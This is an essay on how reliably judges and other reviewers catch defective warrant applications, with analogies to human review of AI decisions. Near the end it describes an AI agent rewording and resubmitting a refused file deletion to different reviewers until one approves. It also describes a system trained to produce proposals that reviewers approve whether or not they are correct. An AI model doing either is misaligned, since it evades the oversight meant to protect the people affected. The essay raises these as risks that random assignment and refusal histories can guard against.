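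The energy regulator, Ofgem, then made suppliers re-examine their cases. Its *Market compliance review* (2026) found that 1,925 of more than 150,000 accounts, or about 1.3%, should not have had a prepayment meter. Including lesser failings, such as poor record-keeping and unaffordable repayment rates, 46,027 customers were affected. Its earlier announcement, *Suppliers commit to a further £18.6million customer compensation and debt write off*, had put wrongful installations under warrant at fewer than 1% of cases.

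Magistrates refused 56 applications in 2022, so they could have caught half of the bad ones only if they let through no more than 56. Ofgem's review found far more errors, 1,925, but the comparison is rough. The review covered 13 months, included smart meters that suppliers switched remotely without a warrant, and left out British Gas, OVO and Utilita. Some of the errors may also have occurred only after the magistrates had ruled. If only a tenth of the 1,925 cases were defects that a magistrate could have found in an application, about 192 got through, and the detection rate was at most 56 ÷ (56 + 192), or 23%. The law was partly to blame because it did not require suppliers to show that a warrant was a last resort. Magistrates lacked information and, for some defects, the authority to refuse.

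The suspension did not make courts noticeably stricter about other energy warrants. *Courts continue to grant entry warrants to energy firms*, a summary of reporting by the *i* newspaper from the campaign group End Fuel Poverty Coalition, says courts later granted energy firms more than 13,000 warrants to enter homes and businesses and refused two applications. The refusal rate was about the same in 2022. The companies' voluntary halt to forced installations made exceptions for business premises and safety, but the newspaper reports that the Ministry of Justice keeps no data on why firms request warrants.

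### What a sample of ten can catch

Prepayment-meter hearings resumed in 2024 after *Directions from the Senior Presiding Judge and Chief Magistrate* (Edis, 2024) lifted their suspension. Chief Magistrate Paul Goldspring set new rules. A supplier must now give the customer 15 business days' notice of the application, normally try to contact them at least ten times, and visit the home to check on the people there. The debt must exceed £200. Goldspring recommended that the court examine five applications on a list of fewer than 100, or ten on a longer list. If those are satisfactory, it can grant the rest together.

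If a court samples 10% of applications and refuses only the faulty ones in that sample, it cannot catch much more than 10% of all the faulty applications. A sample of ten is 10% of a list of 100, but only 1% of a list of 1,000.

Nation.Cymru's *Government and judge back secretive courts for warrants to break into homes* (2026) describes a hearing at Uxbridge in November 2024 that a journalist was allowed to attend. A debt company's agent sought warrants for more than 100 properties. The magistrate picked ten to check, and two did not meet the rules on warning the occupiers. The agent withdrew those two. The magistrate checked two more, found that they met the rules, and then approved everything else on the list.

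Two of the 12 applications examined were therefore defective. If the other 88 on a list of 100 were defective at the same rate, about 15 more defective applications were approved. Twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. Still, the hearing looks like the weak reviewer in the table above, with about 98% of applications approved and most of the defects missed. Because the agent withdrew the two defective applications, the official count might not show any refusals.

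A sample works much better as a test of the whole list. If 20 applications out of 100 are defective, a random sample of ten has a 90% chance of including at least one. The magistrate at Uxbridge found two and could have sent the entire list back for checking. That would have delayed the sound applications but stopped the defective ones from going through that day. Even then, the court could find only what the agent disclosed, because it had no access to the evidence behind each application.

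Goldspring has since reviewed the system and defended it. He said courts "do not independently verify information presented to them" and are not there to investigate how companies operate. Baroness Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, supported him, and the government has signalled that it is content with the arrangements. Goldspring may well be right about the magistrate's legal role, but under it the applicants do most of the checking.

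### The defence that applicants filter themselves

The main defence of high approval rates is that applicants know the standard and rarely submit anything that falls short of it. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this may explain much of what they found in Utah, though they argue that judges also miss defects. Self-filtering is especially plausible for wiretaps. They cost an average of $92,963 each in 2025, according to U.S. Courts, so investigators are unlikely to plan one around a careless application.

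The reviewer may even deserve credit for the filtering, since officers have more reason to hold back a weak application if they expect the judge to catch it. Whether this works depends on what a refusal costs them. Suppose an officer has a weak application, gains g if the judge approves it and loses c if the judge refuses it. The judge refuses weak applications with probability d, so the officer's expected gain from submitting is

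(1 − d)g − dc

This is positive only when d is below g/(g + c). If the loss from a refusal is three times the gain from an approval (c = 3g), the threshold is 25%, so a judge who catches just over a quarter of weak applications would deter them all. If the loss is only a fifth of the gain (c = 0.2g), the threshold rises to 83%, and a judge who catches 60% deters nobody.

The model leaves out the officer's conscience and assumes that officers know roughly how often the judge catches weak applications. It still shows why a 100% approval rate can be consistent with excellent review. If judges are strict and refusals have serious consequences for officers, officers submit no weak applications and judges have none to refuse. But this may be hard to maintain, because officers who never see a refusal will eventually have little reason to believe that the judge is strict.

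Easy resubmission weakens the deterrent. If an officer can edit a refused application and send it back in a few minutes, the loss c is small and the officer gets more chances. Suppose a judge catches 60% of weak applications and each attempt is independent. An officer willing to try three times will fail only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. In practice, the failure rate is probably higher when the same judge sees the application again, since a judge who recognises it may look harder at it. Utah's successful resubmissions were also not necessarily weak, since officers may have repaired many of them.

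The British Gas case is a reason not to assume that applicants will screen their own applications. Its management received an external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 that pointed to some of the failings behind its wrongful meter installations. Ofgem concluded that the company took sufficient action only after the regulator began investigating. During much of this period, magistrates were very unlikely to refuse a warrant, and a refusal would have affected only one property. The settlement with Ofgem included a £20 million payment and the cancellation of up to £70 million of customers' debt. A company that expects penalties on that scale has a reason to check its applications even if the court does not.

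For an AI system that loses nothing when a person refuses its proposal, c is zero and the threshold is 100%. No realistic reviewer could deter such a system, and most do not factor in the risk of refusal anyway. Any deterrent has to work on the operator. An insurer whose AI system wrongly rejects claims may save money each time the reviewing employee misses an error, while an override takes a few minutes of staff time. The insurer would have more reason to fix the system if every override led to an investigation. Training the system on reviewers' decisions could also help, but it may teach the system to produce proposals that reviewers approve, whether or not they are correct. Showing that an AI system's proposals are good therefore requires evidence beyond a high approval rate.

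### When judges with similar caseloads disagree

Comparing judges partly solves this problem. In Utah, some judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. If two judges receive similar applications, q is the same for both, so the difference between their approval rates must come from d or f. At least one of them is then approving defective applications or refusing sound ones.

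If one judge approves 80% of warrant applications and another approves 99%, they would disagree about at least 19 if both ruled on the same 100. The rates alone don't show which judge is right. If every refusal by the stricter judge is correct, at least 20% of applications are defective, and the more lenient judge catches no more than one defect in 20. If the lenient judge makes no mistakes, only 1% are defective, and the stricter judge wrongly refuses about 19% of the sound ones. The truth could also lie between these extremes. Some legal scholars might object that a standard as loose as probable cause does not always have one right answer. In that case, the gap shows that whether police may search a home can depend on which judge is on duty.

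Small caseloads can create misleading differences between judges' approval rates. De Figueiredo and colleagues included only judges with more than 30 decisions, but that minimum is still low. If every judge had the same 7% chance of refusing each application, a judge with 31 decisions would approve all of them about 10% of the time and fewer than 80% of them about once in 200 times. Either result would be very unlikely for a judge with 281 applications, the average caseload. Mistakes in using the duty rota to identify who made each refusal could also exaggerate some differences and hide others.

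The caseloads are also not perfectly comparable, because officers sometimes waited for a judge they preferred. If officers kept their weakest applications away from strict judges, those judges saw better applications than their colleagues did, and the approval rates understate the real difference in standards.

The judges' backgrounds provide some further evidence that the differences come from the reviewers. After accounting for district, time and other characteristics of the judge, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that former prosecutors were less likely to approve applications, with an odds ratio of 0.7. The article describes this as 0.7 approvals for every approval by another judge, which overstates the effect. Odds are the number of approvals per refusal, so if other judges approve 93% of applications, former prosecutors would approve about 90%. The odds ratio for judges with law degrees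 was 0.4. If these judges approve 93%, similar judges without law degrees would approve about 97%.

Judges with law degrees also took more than five minutes longer on average, but this estimate is uncertain because only about 7% of the judges lacked one. None of these comparisons proves that a judge's background causes the difference. But a judge's training has no bearing on whether an affidavit establishes probable cause, so if the applications are similar, it should not predict the result.

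De Figueiredo and colleagues argue from the spread in approval rates that the average judge is not a rubber stamp, since judges who signed everything would not differ. They also suspect that judges who approve everything may be treating review as a formality, because most other judges refuse at least 4% to 5% of applications. Both conclusions are reasonable, though the second depends on the other judges' refusals being mostly correct. Comparing approval rates would not raise the same suspicion about a group of reviewers who all approve 98%, even if they all missed the same defects.

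## What happens when the applicant chooses the reviewer

Some judges refuse far more applications than others in the same district, so an officer with a weak application has a reason to care who reads it. The officer can take it to a judge who asks few questions, hold it until a strict judge goes off duty, or try another judge after a refusal. These practices are called magistrate shopping, or judge shopping.

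Suppose a district has five judges, who would refuse 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 10% of weak applications. Their average detection rate is 56%. The table shows how that rate changes if officers know which judges are lenient.

| How a weak application reaches a judge | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| The court draws a judge at random, and a refusal is final | 56% |
| The officer can wait out one shift, and so gets the more lenient of two judges | 36% |
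| The court draws a judge at random, but the officer can try two others after refusals | 14% |
| The officer picks any judge | 10% |

The third row assumes that the judges decide independently, which overstates the effect of trying again, because all of them would probably notice a glaring defect. In the last row, only the most lenient judge's standard matters, so making the other four stricter would change nothing.

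### Twenty warrants from one judge

Benner and Samarkos (2000), in *Searching for Narcotics in San Diego*, looked at who signed the city's search warrants in the first half of 1998. They took every odd-numbered warrant in the court's log, 248 in all, and found that 122 were mainly for drugs. Twenty-four judges signed those 122 warrants. An even split would have been about five each, but the busiest judge signed 20 and most signed three or fewer. Six judges signed 73% of them.

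These figures are slightly inconsistent, though not by enough to matter here. The article also says that three judges signed 38%, or 46 warrants. If those were the busiest three, the third signed at most 13, so the next three signed at most 13 each and the top six signed at most 70%.

To see whether chance could explain the pattern, the researchers used a chi-square test. For each judge, it squares the gap between the actual and expected number of warrants and divides by the expected number. It then adds up the results:

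χ² = Σ (actual − expected)² ÷ expected

If a court assigns warrants randomly to 24 judges, χ² will average 23 (the degrees of freedom) and will exceed 35 only about one time in twenty. In San Diego it was 174.3, of which the busiest judge contributed about 44.

The test shows that the split was uneven but is a poor guide to how uneven, because χ² also grows with the number of warrants. The same figures give a more readable measure:

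effective number of reviewers = reviewers ÷ (1 + χ² ÷ items)

For San Diego this is 24 ÷ (1 + 174.3 ÷ 122), or about 10. The work was as concentrated as if ten judges had shared it equally and the other fourteen had done none. The true concentration may have been higher, because the count leaves out any judge who signed no drug warrants.

A duty rota cannot explain most of this. San Diego used one after hours, but judges signed 86% of the warrants between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when officers could approach any judge. One or two busy detectives cannot explain it either. About seventy officers obtained the warrants and none had more than six, so at least four officers must have gone to the busiest judge.

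The officers may have had good reasons. One of the six popular judges said he never kept an officer waiting. If he was in court, the bailiff would swear in the officer and bring the judge the affidavit, which he would read while presiding over the hearing. A veteran officer said his colleagues went to judges who knew criminal law and made themselves available, but he admitted that some judges were known for granting warrants liberally.

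Other details in the article support the innocent explanation. Five of the six judges were former prosecutors, and in Utah former prosecutors approved slightly fewer applications than their colleagues. Police who searched promptly on warrants from four of those five had a good record of finding drugs. A legal adviser had already checked 98% of the affidavits. Benner and Samarkos therefore have good evidence that officers chose their judges, but little evidence that this let bad warrants through. They could hardly have found such evidence in their sample, which contains no refused applications.

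A judge's availability is hard to separate from his leniency. A judge who reads an affidavit during a hearing in another case is easy to reach partly because he gives the affidavit less attention.

### "To reduce the hassle"

Van Duizend and colleagues report a similar concentration in the seven-city project of the early 1980s, where a fifth of the judges reviewed at least 45% of the applications. In some cities this had little to do with judge shopping. River City had only one magistrate on duty during weekday working hours, who handled 45% of its applications. In Plains City, half the applications went to two magistrates whose courtrooms were next to police headquarters.

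A test for equal shares would flag River City even though officers there had no choice of reviewer during the day. A fairer test compares each reviewer's count with the count expected if items were assigned at random among the reviewers on duty. If four reviewers were available when an item arrived, each one's expected count rises by a quarter. If only one was available, that reviewer's expected count rises by one, and the test no longer flags the result.

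The pattern in Forest City is harder to excuse. Officers there could go to any judge on the county or municipal bench, and one judge signed 53% of the sampled warrants. The judge attributed this to living near an expressway exit, which was convenient at night, but also recalled refusing only one application in more than fifteen years. In River City, researchers watched magistrates refuse seven of 84 applications. The comparison is loose, because the Forest City figure comes from the judge's memory and being observed may have made the River City magistrates stricter. Still, Forest City's officers almost certainly noticed that their favourite judge hardly ever refused an application.

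Several people in the project admitted that officers shopped for judges. A prosecutor acknowledged that officers sometimes took applications to judges who did not press deeply into the facts. In Mountain City, officers systematically tried to avoid at least one demanding judge, although the court rotated responsibility for warrants. Officers said that if they disliked the duty judge, they went to another. The other judges seldom asked whether they had tried the duty judge first, so the rotation was not enforced and did not prevent shopping.

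A Forest City sergeant said that officers chose undemanding judges at night "to reduce the hassle", and not mainly to slip improper warrants through. That is probably true of most officers. But an officer can make a mistake without knowing it, and avoiding a judge's questions to save time also means avoiding the question that would have exposed the mistake.

### Waiting for Monday

Utah usually has one judge on call in each district, so officers have limited choice at any given moment but can wait for a different judge. Several officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they knew which judges to avoid and had often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

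The timestamps seem to support this. The researchers considered comparing applications submitted just before and just after a shift change. This would have been close to an experiment if officers did not choose which side of the change to submit on. The researchers decided against it because they saw "strong empirical indications" that officers did choose, but they give no figures and leave the subject for a later study. The Utah evidence therefore supports the claim that officers wait for judges, but it does not support any estimate of how often they do.

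The length of judges' shifts should limit how often officers wait for a different judge. Where judges change weekly, generally at 8 a.m. on Monday, waiting from Sunday evening delays an officer by one night. Waiting from the start of a monthly shift would take several weeks, and the evidence may be gone by then. Most waiting probably happens in the last day or two before a change.

The timing of applications can help measure whether officers wait for a more lenient judge. A rise on Monday morning isn't enough evidence, because the working week is starting anyway. But if the rise is larger when a lenient judge replaces a strict one than when a strict judge replaces a lenient one, officers are probably waiting. Drink-driving warrants should show no such difference, because officers can't delay them.

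### Asking again after a refusal

An officer whose application is refused can also submit it to another judge. Most of the Utah applications that were refused at first were later approved, but de Figueiredo and colleagues do not report how many of those approvals came from a different judge. Their data are poorly suited to answering this because they had to infer which judge had refused an application. Where they inferred this from who later approved it, the data would not show a switch of judges.

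Utah's software gives the judge some help with a summary bar that shows the officer's name, the type of warrant, and whether anyone has viewed the affidavit before. The researchers' list of the bar's contents does not include the earlier judge's reason for refusing, which the next judge most needs. An officer might also keep the earlier viewing from showing by starting a new application instead of resubmitting the old one.

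Banning second attempts would be a mistake, because judges also refuse sound applications. If each judge wrongly refuses 5% of them, and three judges decide independently, all three will refuse the same sound application only once in 8,000 times. But while the officer can ask for another opinion after a refusal, the person whose home is to be searched cannot ask for one after an approval, so second opinions correct only wrong refusals.

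### When a queue picks the reviewer

Human review of AI decisions can produce the same result without anyone trying to shop. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example puts its AI system's proposed refusals into a shared queue, and each employee takes the next claim when free. One employee spends a minute on each claim and catches 10% of the errors. Another spends five minutes and catches 60%. The fast employee will handle five claims out of every six, so the two of them together catch

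(5/6 × 10%) + (1/6 × 60%) ≈ 18%

of the errors. If they split the claims equally, they would catch 35%. The insurer never decided to favour the careless reviewer, but the queue does so automatically. Software that routes claims to minimise waiting time could make this worse, since the quickest way to clear a claim is to send it to the person who approves fastest.

AI systems can also make repeated attempts with much less effort than police officers can. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, needs permission to delete files. A reviewer refuses, so the agent resubmits the same deletion as "clearing unused data", and the request goes to a different reviewer. If each reviewer independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the deletion has an 88% chance of being approved within twenty attempts. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the agent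 simply rewords and retries every failed step.

The danger comes from spreading the twenty requests among reviewers who each see only one, because a single reviewer who saw them all would soon recognise them.

### What random assignment fixes and what it costs

If the court or company assigns reviewers at random, an applicant gains nothing from knowing who is lenient. Waiting for a shift change becomes less useful, because the next reviewer drawn may be no more lenient. Random assignment would also correct the bias in the insurer's queue, provided that each claim stays with the employee drawn instead of passing to whoever is free.

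Random assignment does much less about repeated attempts. In the five-judge example, it stops 56% of weak applications if a refusal is final but only 14% if the officer can try two more judges, because each attempt is another chance to draw a judge who will approve. The next reviewer therefore needs to see that someone has already refused the request, why, and what has changed since. The history should include withdrawn requests, or an applicant who expects a refusal can withdraw and start again with a clean record.

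For AI systems, the history should be attached to the proposed action, not its description. The text comparison that the Utah researchers used to find near-identical affidavits would catch a request with a few words changed, but probably not one that a language model had rewritten from scratch. The claim number, the file to be deleted or the account to be charged is harder to disguise.

Van Duizend and colleagues suggested that court officials monitor how warrant work was distributed and raise any large imbalance at judges' meetings. They also suggested that a court could give all the work to one judge for a long period, with a backup. Applicants could then no longer choose their reviewer, but every application would depend on one person's standard, and no colleague would have similar cases for comparison. Their third suggestion was a telephone switchboard that could assign judges at random.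 Border City already used a switchboard to connect and record telephone applications, and its procedure took half the usual time, so a neutral intermediary need not be slow.

Random assignment can still slow down review. The insurer's fast employee can clear 60 claims an hour and the careful one 12, for a total of 72. If the insurer divides the claims equally, the pair can keep up with only 24 an hour, because the careful employee still clears 12 and the fast one is idle most of the time. The insurer would have to hire more people or accept a backlog. Managers will notice the backlog before they notice the errors, even though some of the lost speed had little value because the fast employee missed nine errors in ten.

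Delay can also lead applicants to avoid review altogether. A Mountain City detective said that waiting for a judge could "take all day", and many officers in the project avoided warrants by getting the resident's consent. One described telling a reluctant resident that a colleague would stay in the house until the warrant arrived, and said people very rarely held out after that. If random assignment makes review too slow, the insurer may exempt more claims from review, which would leave customers worse off than a lenient reviewer would.

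Random assignment can also send a case to someone without the relevant expertise. San Diego's officers said they preferred judges who knew criminal law, which was reasonable, and a claim that involves a rare illness should go to an employee who understands it. An organisation can keep most of the benefit of expertise by drawing reviewers at random from the people qualified for each type of case. But somebody independent of the applicant has to decide the type, and each pool needs several people, because if it has only one, anyone who can influence the category can choose the reviewer.

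A visible refusal history also has a drawback, because the second reviewer may copy the first and leave a wrong refusal in place. To avoid this, the second reviewer could record a provisional decision before seeing the earlier one, then explain any disagreement. This takes more time, so it may be worth doing only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Applicants can also shop for a reviewer at an earlier stage. Where prosecutors screened applications before a judge saw them, Van Duizend and colleagues heard complaints of "prosecutor shopping". An insurer that assigns its final reviewers at random could have the same problem if the team running the AI system chooses who checks the claims first.

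## What auditors find when they reread approved applications

Choosing a lenient judge does harm only if that judge approves applications that should have been denied. To count those approvals, someone has to reread the approved files without rushing, because the number cannot be worked out from timestamps, approval rates or duty rotas.

As with the energy-meter warrants, that count also limits the detection rate, d, to at most refusals ÷ (refusals + defective approvals).

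### Mostly sound files in Utah

De Figueiredo and colleagues put 1,000 approved Utah warrants in random order and read the first 231, stopping when they felt they had seen enough. For each one, they read the affidavit, the warrant and the "return", the officer's list of what the search found. They noted whether important facts were missing, whether the search was too broad, and whether the case rested entirely on anonymous informants. As they expected, they found that judges had rightly approved most of the warrants but not all.

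"Several" of the warrants had a very thin basis at best. In one case, officers had stopped a car and found a stolen gun under the passenger's seat, and a judge allowed them to take DNA swabs from two suspects. The officers may have hoped to match the DNA to traces on the gun, but that reason was not in the affidavit. In another case, an officer had traced child sexual abuse material to one internet subscriber. The researchers praised his investigation, but the warrant let him search everyone who lived in the house, which he had justified only by his experience of similar cases. Many more warrants had smaller faults, such as a missing address or confusing prose, and nearly all of those still met the standard.

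The researchers then read 40 of the 1,863 minute warrants. One was a search warrant that should clearly have been an arrest warrant. Many of the affidavits never named the suspected crime, although a reader could work it out. More seriously, several warrants gave police broad access to phones and data without enough supporting facts.

The oddest warrant was for a phone. The officer seems to have been investigating drug offences, but the form gave the "premises" to be searched as "a rose gold iPhone". The affidavit ended with four sentences of facts, which named a person. The judge apparently let the software copy the officer's entries into the warrant, and approved it in 39 seconds. It authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but identified no owner or address, which a judge who read it before signing would have noticed. De Figueiredo and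 colleagues think the mistake was probably harmless, but on its face the warrant covered anybody's phone that fitted the description.

The same sample included a no-knock application that a judge approved in 46 seconds, but the researchers do not report that it lacked probable cause. A judge can approve a sound application without reading it, so the soundness of an application does not prove that anyone checked it.

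The article reports only that "several" of the 231 warrants were deficient. If that meant five, for example, the rate in the sample would be 2.2%, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.7% and 5%. At 2.2%, about 645 of the 29,817 approvals in the timed data would be defective. Judges refused 2,195 applications, so their detection rate would be at most 2,195 ÷ (2,195 + 645), or 77%. This limit is generous, but it allows for the possibility that judges catch most of the defects a reader can see. The study would have been much more useful if it had included the actual count.

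### Sixty-one bad files in Toronto

A Canadian study did publish a count, and the result was far worse. In 1999 a judge, Casey Hill, a prosecutor, Scott Hutchison, and a defence lawyer, Leslie Pringle, examined 100 search-warrant files from Toronto. A former federal prosecutor's blog post, *Are the Majority of Search Warrants Issued in Canada Actually Illegal?* (2015), says they drew the files at random from the downtown courthouse. The Globe and Mail's *Most Search Warrants Flawed, Report Says* (1999) gives these results:

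| Finding | Files out of 100 |
|---|---|
| At least one legally significant defect | 69 |
| A court would have ruled the warrant invalid if challenged | 61 |
| More than one defect | 43 |
| Errors in describing the things to be seized | 35 |
| Nothing to link those things to the place | 20 |
| No acceptable grounds to believe in an offence | 10 |

In one file, an officer who wanted information about a person's job had asked for permission to seize the person, and apparently got it.

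Courts had refused only 7% of the applications. The hundred files seem to include the refused ones, because Hutchison remarked that courts had declined some "for no discernible reason". If so, the courts caught at most seven of the 61 invalid applications, or about 11%. Refusing 7% of applications at random would catch 7% of the invalid ones on average, so the Toronto courts did little better than chance, if they did better at all.

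An older study suggests that these results did not just reflect three unusually strict readers. *The Impact of the Charter on the Law of Search and Seizure* (Quigley, 2008) describes a 1983 paper for which the Law Reform Commission of Canada asked a panel of judges to evaluate a sample of warrants. The judges found only about 40% valid. Before 1982, Canadian courts admitted evidence however the police had obtained it. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms then allowed courts to exclude improperly obtained evidence, but Quigley concludes from the Toronto figures that warrants had apparently not improved. The two samples may not be comparable, so they cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that the threat of losing evidence later was not enough to make applications sound.

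Utah's warrants may be better than Toronto's were, but part of the gap probably comes from what the auditors chose to count. The Utah researchers treated a missing address as a fault that usually raised no constitutional concern, while the Toronto team counted vague or mistaken descriptions among its most common defects. Summarizing the results can also change what a figure means. Quigley writes that 69% of the Toronto warrants should not have been issued, but that is the newspaper's figure for files with a significant defect, not for invalid warrants.

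### What a judge could have seen in Louisville

After Breonna Taylor's death, the U.S. Department of Justice investigated the Louisville police and published its findings in 2023. Its reviewers, who included a former federal judge, a former police chief and a former FBI agent, read a random sample of drug and major-crime warrant applications from 2016 to 2021. The department reported that a "significant number" lacked probable cause, but its section on warrants gives neither the size of the sample nor the share that failed. Because of these omissions, and because the department was building a legal case against the city, its findings are better evidence of how applications fail than of how often they do.

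Some of the failures were obvious from the applications themselves. One officer ticked "Other" on a form listing possible grounds for a search and left the lines beside it blank, but the court still issued the warrant. Another warrant was based on visitors making "short stays" at a man's home, although no officer had seen drugs there or stopped a visitor who was carrying any.

Judges could not have detected other failures from the application. Police used one informant more than 40 times after that person's authorisation had expired. The affidavits in such cases tended to repeat stock language about the informant's reliability. A careful judge could have asked what accurate information the informant had given before, but only the police department's records showed that the authorisation had expired.

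A careful reviewer can find a visible defect in the document alone. A hidden defect is a false or omitted fact that the reviewer can discover only from the underlying evidence. The application to search Taylor's home had both. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations showed that officers had committed perjury, which the judge could not have seen. The affidavit also gave little or no reason for entering without knocking, a defect the judge could have seen.

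### Checking the facts behind the page

The best evidence on hidden defects comes from the FBI. Its agents must keep a file with a document to support every fact in an application to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The FBI adopted this rule, called the Woods Procedures, in 2001 after the court complained of errors in 75 applications. A supervisor must also certify that the file supports every statement.

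The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, its internal watchdog, compared 29 approved applications with their files. It released early results in March 2020 and the rest in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The FBI could not find the original file for four applications. In each of the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or did not clearly support. They counted about 20 such problems per application, and about 65 in the worst one.

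Government lawyers then searched other FBI records and found support for many of the doubtful statements. The department eventually told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It judged four of the errors "material", meaning they could have influenced the decision on probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined it.

One of the four errors concerned a target who had expressed support for an organisation. The application left out evidence that the target had said this to provoke law enforcement. Another application described support for a group when the evidence showed support for a cause. A third error was a date for the target's use of a financial account that the records did not clearly support. The fourth was a missing statement about an informant's reliability. An attentive judge might have noticed that omission, but could not have found the other three by reading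 the application, because false statements can look the same as true ones.

Lawfare, a website on national-security law, described the errors as "mostly technical mistakes" that had affected no decision. That is probably true of most of them, such as the 42 wrong dates. But a wrong date can also mean that nobody compared the statement with the document, and the same lapse would let a serious error through. Only 2% of the errors were material, but they occurred in three of the 29 applications, or about 10%. The auditors picked the 29 by judgement rather than at random, so neither percentage applies to FBI applications in general. The department that filed the applications also decided which errors were material.

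The audit probably understates the hidden defects, because the auditors did not look for relevant facts the applications left out. The Inspector General did consider omissions in an earlier review of four applications against one person, published in 2019, and found significant errors or omissions in all four.

The supervisors' check seems to have failed as well. Supervisors signed to certify that the files were complete, but the files generally held no evidence of how thoroughly anyone had checked them. The FBI had added this second human sign-off to catch what the court could not see, but it may have been close to nominal.

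### When an AI system summarises its own decision

An employee who sees only an AI system's summary of its decision is in the same position as the surveillance court. Suppose the insurer's system proposes to refuse a claim because the customer reported a leak after 45 days and the policy allows 30. If the system misread the date on the customer's email, its summary will probably repeat the wrong date, and the refusal will follow logically from it. The employee can check the policy clause and the arithmetic but not the date. A summary may also omit an email because the system overlooked it, not because the system is hiding it.

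Let v be the share of defects that are visible in the summary, and dᵥ the share of those that the employee catches. If the employee has no other evidence and refuses nothing by luck, then

d = v × dᵥ

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong, and 40 of those mistakes are visible in the summary. A reader who catches 90% of those 40 stops 36 wrong refusals, or 36% of all the wrong ones. Giving the reader more time could prevent at most four more, because the other 60 mistakes don't show in the summary.

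An auditor who reread only the summaries would miss most of the employee's mistakes. The employee let through 964 refusals, of which 64 (6.6%) were wrong. Only four of those mistakes are visible in the summaries, so even a perfect auditor would report an error rate of 0.4%. The auditor would need the claim files to find the other 60.

The insurer could also require the system to link each statement in a summary to its source, much as the Woods Procedures require. The employee could then check the date of the email in seconds. The FBI's experience suggests that links do little good unless somebody opens them, and a link cannot lead to a document that the system ignored. For a sample of claims, the auditor should therefore read the original documents and decide the claim before reading the summary.

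Auditors can also check a reviewer's written reasons, but German practice shows that the reviewer may not have written them. Albrecht, Dorsch and Krüpe describe a Bielefeld University study, published in part in 2003, that focused on the reasons given for telephone-interception orders and found deficits in the system of control. But according to the Humanistische Union, a German civil-liberties group, many prosecutors' offices draft the judge's whole order in advance, sometimes on the court's letterhead. The group says that in most cases the judge only adds a date and a signature, so the person affected cannot tell whether any judicial review took place. Even a fully reasoned order may then show only that the prosecutor was careful. If the insurer's software fills in the employee's reason for approving a refusal, an auditor will learn just as little from it.

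### Missing files, strict auditors and hindsight

Even a careful audit can mislead if certain files are missing. Nobody can estimate how often Utah's judges refuse sound applications without seeing the ones they refused. De Figueiredo and colleagues also could not download sealed files. In San Diego, Benner and Samarkos found 11 sealed warrants while drawing their sample and replaced each with the next available one.

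Those exclusions may matter a lot. Louisville police asked to seal about a quarter of their applications, and the Justice Department found problems with probable cause three times as often in sealed applications as in unsealed ones. If both figures apply to the same set of applications, the sealed quarter contains half of all the applications with problems, and an auditor who skipped it would underestimate the overall problem rate by a third.

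Disagreement between auditors distorts the defect count most when defects are rare. If 20 of 1,000 approved files are defective, an auditor who finds all 20 but also wrongly marks 3% of the sound files as defective will report about 49 defects, 29 of them false alarms. Two people reading each file independently would expose much of this error, but they would not expose a standard that both applied too strictly. In Toronto, occasional errors like these could not have produced 61 invalid files out of 100, but an overly strict standard could have inflated the number.

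Knowing how a search turned out can also sway an auditor in either direction. Quigley warns that people are tempted to excuse a bad search when it uncovers evidence, and advises judging it as if the suspect were innocent. The Louisville findings could lead readers to fault a sound warrant because the search failed, since several of their examples end with police finding nothing. If a warrant only just meets a 50% standard, the search should find nothing half the time. The Utah researchers knew what each search had found. They also knew which 40 warrants judges had approved within a minute, so they may have been more likely to see signs of haste in those.

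Auditors would avoid most of this bias if they did not see the result, the review time or the original decision until they had reached a verdict. They should also receive some refused files, unmarked, among the approved ones. If every file had been approved, auditors would know that another reviewer had already accepted it and might defer to that decision.

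## What experiments show about people who check mostly correct work

Auditors can misjudge which files are defective, but researchers running an experiment plant the errors themselves, so they know the right answer for every item. They can measure the detection rate (d) and the false-refusal rate (f) directly, instead of using approval rates to work out limits on them. They can also change one condition at a time, such as how common errors are, to see what makes people miss them. The drawback is that participants usually work for an hour or two at most, and their mistakes harm nobody.

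### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It suggests that reviewers catch a smaller share of defects as defects become rarer.

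In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff offered a more hopeful explanation. They suspected that people often noticed the target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to search pictures for tools and let half of them press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed by people who could not correct | Missed by people who could, before corrections | The same people, after corrections |
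|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections removed most of the rise in misses. But each group had only ten people, so the remaining increase from 4% to 10% may be real even though it was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff also noted that their participants took under three seconds per picture on average, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Hasty keypresses are therefore less likely to explain the mistakes of a radiologist, or of a judge who spends three minutes on an affidavit, than those of an employee who clicks "approve" every few seconds. An insurer could cheaply test whether haste explains its employees' mistakes by letting them take back an approval before it takes effect.

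Psychologists separate two possible reasons for a rise in misses. People may become less able to tell bad items from good ones, or they may want more evidence before they object. The usual measures are sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(d) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(d) + z(f)]

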